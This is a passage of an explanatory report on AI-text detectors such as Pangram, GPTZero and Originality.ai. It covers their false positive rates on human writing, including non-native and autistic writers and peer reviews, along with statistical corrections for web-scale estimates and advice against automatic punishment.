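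AITDNA is small, and its writers worked in a special editor rather than a normal chatbot. Many conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a model but not generate them, so peer review offers a test of a rule already in use. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews. They then tested GPTZero and Pangram 3.0, the commercial version of EditLens.

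| Review | Pangram: "AI" | GPTZero: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 1.0% |
| Human, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by a model from a human's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by a model with a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The detectors gave similar results when only the "AI" label counted, but Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% that way. A conference that banned all AI use would catch most polished reviews with GPTZero and miss most of them with Pangram.

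The expanded reviews are a harder case for the rule itself. The main points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, so a model wrote most of the sentences, but the main judgments were a person's. Someone might accept such a review if they care about the judgments, but not if they care about the prose. Models also sometimes added new content when asked only to polish, especially if they were given the paper or a generous word limit, so a reviewer could break the rule by accident.

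In a survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), some reviewers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, proposed allowing models to help with expression but not judgment. One suggested forming every opinion independently and using a model only to refine the wording. Many respondents thought conferences should hold reviewers responsible for what they sign instead of policing how they use models.

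A detector can help enforce a rule about the amount of machine wording, but someone still has to choose the limit and decide what happens above it. In 2026 NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had Pangram score the sections of 969 position papers, and it flagged every section in 273 of them. The organisers cautioned that this meant substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not that a model had written all of it. NeurIPS decided to reject 178 papers without review and to ask for evidence of substantial human engagement in 123 others.

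Drafts and prompt records would be better evidence of whether a writer followed a rule about ideas or intentions. Dycke and colleagues relied on their editor's log, not the finished texts, to determine which sentences came from polishing requests.

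## How often are human writers wrongly flagged, and how should scores be used?

The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some groups more than others comes from a spring 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of these essays, compared with 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and only two by none.

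Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the others. Learners with a small vocabulary tend to choose common words, which makes their writing more predictable. To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 56.7%. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 11.8% after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, so ChatGPT's involvement can't account for the rise. But the two groups of writers also differed in age and assignment, so native language may not explain the whole gap.

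### How much of the problem was length?

Verma and colleagues tested Ghostbuster and four other detectors on the same 91 essays and on two larger samples of non-native writing. TOEFL 11 contains exam essays by speakers of 11 languages, and Lang8 contains posts from a website for language learners. The table shows the share of these human texts that each detector classified correctly.

| | TOEFL 11 | Lang8 | The 91 essays |
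|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 315 words | 77 words | 104 words |
| Ghostbuster | 99.9% | 95.5% | 74.7% |
| Perplexity only | 98.1% | 98.6% | 13.2% |
| DetectGPT | 100% | 98.6% | 63.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| RoBERTa | 98.1% | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Verma and colleagues attribute most of Ghostbuster's drop to length. The TOEFL 11 results fit that explanation, since those essays are three times as long as the 91 essays and Ghostbuster wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them. But the Lang8 posts are even shorter than the 91 essays, and Ghostbuster wrongly flagged 4.5% of the posts, compared with 25.3% of those essays.

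Short length and non-native authorship are therefore not enough to explain the result. The 91 essays seem to be unusually predictable, because the perplexity-only detector flagged 87% of them but only 1.4% of the Lang8 posts. RoBERTa flagged only three of the 91, so even on these essays the error rate depended mostly on the detector.

### Tests on non-native writers in 2025 and 2026

The most reassuring recent evidence comes from real applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who took TOEFL or IELTS. These applicants wrote essays of 250 to 500 words for a competitive programme, so the result may not hold for beginners or for paragraph-long answers. *The misclassification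 of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, also said it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

Much higher figures are still cited. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a review of research on medical students, reports a median FPR of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. These rates are close to those of 2023, and a school should check which detectors the experiments used before applying the rates to a current detector.

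Open detectors can still be very unreliable on non-native writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on manuscripts by non-native writers, both unedited and professionally edited by native speakers. On the unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on token ranks. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25.2%. The extremes are partly due to the method, because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them.

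Comparing the versions avoids some of that problem because the author and content stay the same. Editing lowered the MAGE detector's FPR from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, both rates should have fallen, so polished English can also get a person flagged.

Autistic writers, like non-native speakers, may be wrongly flagged more often than others. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9% of those from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small. The evidence is also indirect, since the forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic and few institutions would use that detector today.

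### Comparing detectors at the same error rate

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, August 2025) was one of the first independent tests of modern commercial detectors. It compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 1,992 human texts from before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text.

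The table shows how often the commercial detectors flagged human texts of different lengths.

| Human texts | Average length | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.75% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

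On texts under 50 words, FPRs varied by kind of writing, reaching 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Originality.ai rejected some of these texts as too short. The rates in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each kind of writing using the same texts they tested on.

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram and GPTZero missed under 3% of each generator's texts. Originality.ai missed 2.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts but 37% of Claude Opus 4's.

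Such results are hard to compare because each detector balances false positives against missed AI text differently. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that users set a "policy cap", the highest FPR they will tolerate, and compare detectors at that rate, as Dugan and colleagues did at 5% for RAID. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's texts that detectors missed at three caps.

| Highest FPR allowed | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
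|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The best detector after Pangram depends on the cap. Originality.ai missed fewer texts than GPTZero at the 5% cap but far more at the 1% cap. OpenAI's detector missed at least 96% of texts at all three caps.

GPTZero's jump from 2.9% to 100% occurs because it wrongly flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human texts, or 0.71%, with scores as high as those of the machine texts. A cap of 0.5% allows only nine false flags, and no threshold could stop flagging five of the 14 without also missing every machine text. A school that could accept a false-flag rate of 0.71% would find GPTZero quite usable.

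The test is also too small to verify very strict caps on the FPR. Jabarian and Imas include a cap of 0.01%, but one false flag among 1,992 texts is already a rate of 0.05%. A detector with no false flags in the test could still have a true FPR of up to about 0.15%.

The collection has no student essays, which is its biggest gap because schools are among the main users of detectors. It also lacks academic papers, a separate sample of non-native writers and human drafts polished by a model. Half of the human texts are excerpts from novels. These excerpts are long and therefore relatively easy to classify, so the overall error rates are probably lower than a typical user would see.

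Epoch AI later tested newer, June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

### Writers who dispute a flag

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged almost all of it as AI-generated, but Kundizeza says it is entirely his own work. A prospective client told Sally McGraw, who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years, that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. According to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), McGraw believes she lost the chance to write a full book proposal because of this, but the client says the reasons were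 experience and fit.

The reason to trust a flag is that current detectors rarely flag human writing by mistake. Pangram says it wrongly flags about one human text in 24,000, and outside tests have also found very few such errors. Desai and colleagues found none among 9,687 English human texts.

Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many writers, who then honestly deny using AI. If Pangram checks 10 million human texts, an error rate of one in 24,000 would mean about 420 false flags. People who did use AI also have a reason to deny it, so the number of disputes in the news is weak evidence of the true error rate.

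Whether the average rate applies to the text in question matters more. Suppose 1 in 20 entries to a writing contest is ghostwritten and a detector catches 97% of them. If its FPR is 1 in 24,000, the chance that a flagged entry is human-written is about 1 in 1,200. If the FPR for that kind of fiction is instead 1%, the chance is about 1 in 6. Pangram measured its rate on English web pages, which is weak evidence of its rate on Zimbabwean literary fiction.

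Agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about three.

At least one disputed flag was certainly wrong. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her 2019 book, and a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors based on predictability can misjudge published text that language models have trained on. That explanation wouldn't apply to an unpublished draft like McGraw's, though a detector could still misjudge the draft because of its style.

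Fear of being wrongly flagged also affects how people write. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. The Week reports that a Slate columnist runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that they pass.

### What could settle an individual case?

The most useful evidence comes from how the writer produced the text. A document's version history can show sentences appearing and changing over days, and notes or early drafts can show where the ideas came from. A teacher can also ask a student to explain the argument or to write something similar under supervision. None of this is conclusive, since people can fake drafts and many honest writers don't keep any.

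Running the detector on the writer's older work tests it directly. If it flags 5 of 20 pieces that the same person wrote before ChatGPT, its flag on a new piece is weak evidence. If it flags none of the 20, its FPR for that writer is probably below 14%. The detector is then unlikely to flag that writer wrongly on a regular basis, but 20 pieces are far too few to show an error rate of one in 24,000. Unpublished pieces are better for this test, because a detector based on predictability may flag published ones for the reason Callison-Burch gives.

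It also helps to specify whether the accusation is that a model wrote the text or edited it. A writer who had a model correct the grammar may honestly deny that AI wrote the text, even though the detector may have correctly identified the model's wording.

Human suspicion is not a safe substitute for a detector. In the study of master's applications, admissions officers' judgments had an AUROC of 0.70. Of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. The officers also rated suspected essays lower, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. A false suspicion can therefore hurt an applicant even if nobody runs a detector.

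### Estimating the share of machine text in a large collection

False flags are easier to correct for when scores are used to estimate a total across many texts. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Pew Research Center in the US, estimated how much of the English-language web shows signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. It sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. An open version of Pangram flagged 10% of the pages in the last snapshot, and 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

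The detector also flagged about 1% of pages in the snapshots from before ChatGPT, which Pew Research Center treats as a sign of false positives. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, the share that the detector flags is:

flagged share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a corrected estimate:

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With 10% flagged, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 100%, p is 9/99, or 9.1%. The TPR on these pages is unknown, so the table also shows p for a TPR of 80%. For each type of web address, the FPR is the average share flagged in 2021 and 2022.

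| Pages | Flagged | FPR | Corrected, TPR 100% | Corrected, TPR 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, July 2026 | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| Dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | 1% | 34.3% | 43.0% |
| .com, early 2026 | 9.35% | 1.07% | 8.4% | 10.5% |
| .org, early 2026 | 4.59% | 0.81% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| .edu, early 2026 | 1.03% | 0.52% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| .gov, early 2026 | 0.76% | 0.31% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

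False flags distort estimates most where machine text is rare. About half of the flags on .edu pages are probably wrong. After correcting for false flags, the share of machine text on .com pages is about 16 times the share on .edu pages, up from 9 times. Missed texts matter more on pages dated after ChatGPT's release, where machine text is common. Correcting for false flags there changes the estimate by less than one percentage point, but if the detector caught only 80% of machine texts, the estimate would rise to 43%.

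The correction can't fix a small or unrepresentative sample. The .gov figure for early 2026 is based on about five flagged pages. Only 10% to 15% of all pages had a detectable date, and they aren't a random selection. The method also assumes that the false positive rate has stayed the same since 2022, which may be wrong if people have started to write more like chatbots.

A detector can estimate a total well and still be unreliable on individual pages, as a comparison of two detectors shows. When the researchers also ran 62,370 of the pages through the commercial detector Pangram 3.3, the two detectors gave similar overall shares and agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages were easy cases that neither flagged. The reported agreement statistics imply that, on average, more than a third of the pages flagged by one detector were not flagged by the other. These disagreements largely cancel out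 in the total, but the owner of a particular page could get a different verdict depending on the detector. Pew Research Center warns against treating a verdict on a single page as definitive.

### Advice from developers and researchers

Verma and colleagues strongly discourage using Ghostbuster in any system that automatically penalises students or other writers. If a flag could harm someone, they want a person to review it together with other evidence. They accept lower-risk uses, such as removing machine text from training data or checking whether an online source may be machine-written.

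In the RAID paper, Dugan and colleagues oppose any disciplinary use of detectors until better standards for evaluating them are widely adopted. Liang and colleagues strongly caution against using detectors in education, particularly on non-native writers' work.

These warnings date from 2023 and 2024, and the best detectors have since become much less likely to flag human text. The objection to automatic punishment still holds, partly because error rates vary so much between products. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays and cites Turnitin's own figure of 0.51%. If a university's students submitted 100,000 human-written papers a year, Pangram would wrongly flag 4 of them at those rates and Turnitin about 500. Punishing even four innocent students automatically would be hard to defend when a teacher could have looked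 at their drafts first.

Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives in education, even though the detector will then miss more machine text. They also call for regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks, because both generators and detectors keep changing. A school can run a small audit of its own by testing each new version of a detector on essays its students wrote before ChatGPT. It should also set a minimum length for the texts it checks, since Pangram's chief executive acknowledges that mistakes are more likely on short texts.

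Publishers can turn down a manuscript without giving a reason. Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which temporarily closed submissions in 2023 after a flood of machine-written stories. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that flagged submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting without accusing protects a writer's reputation, but a writer who never learns about a false flag can't offer their drafts as evidence.
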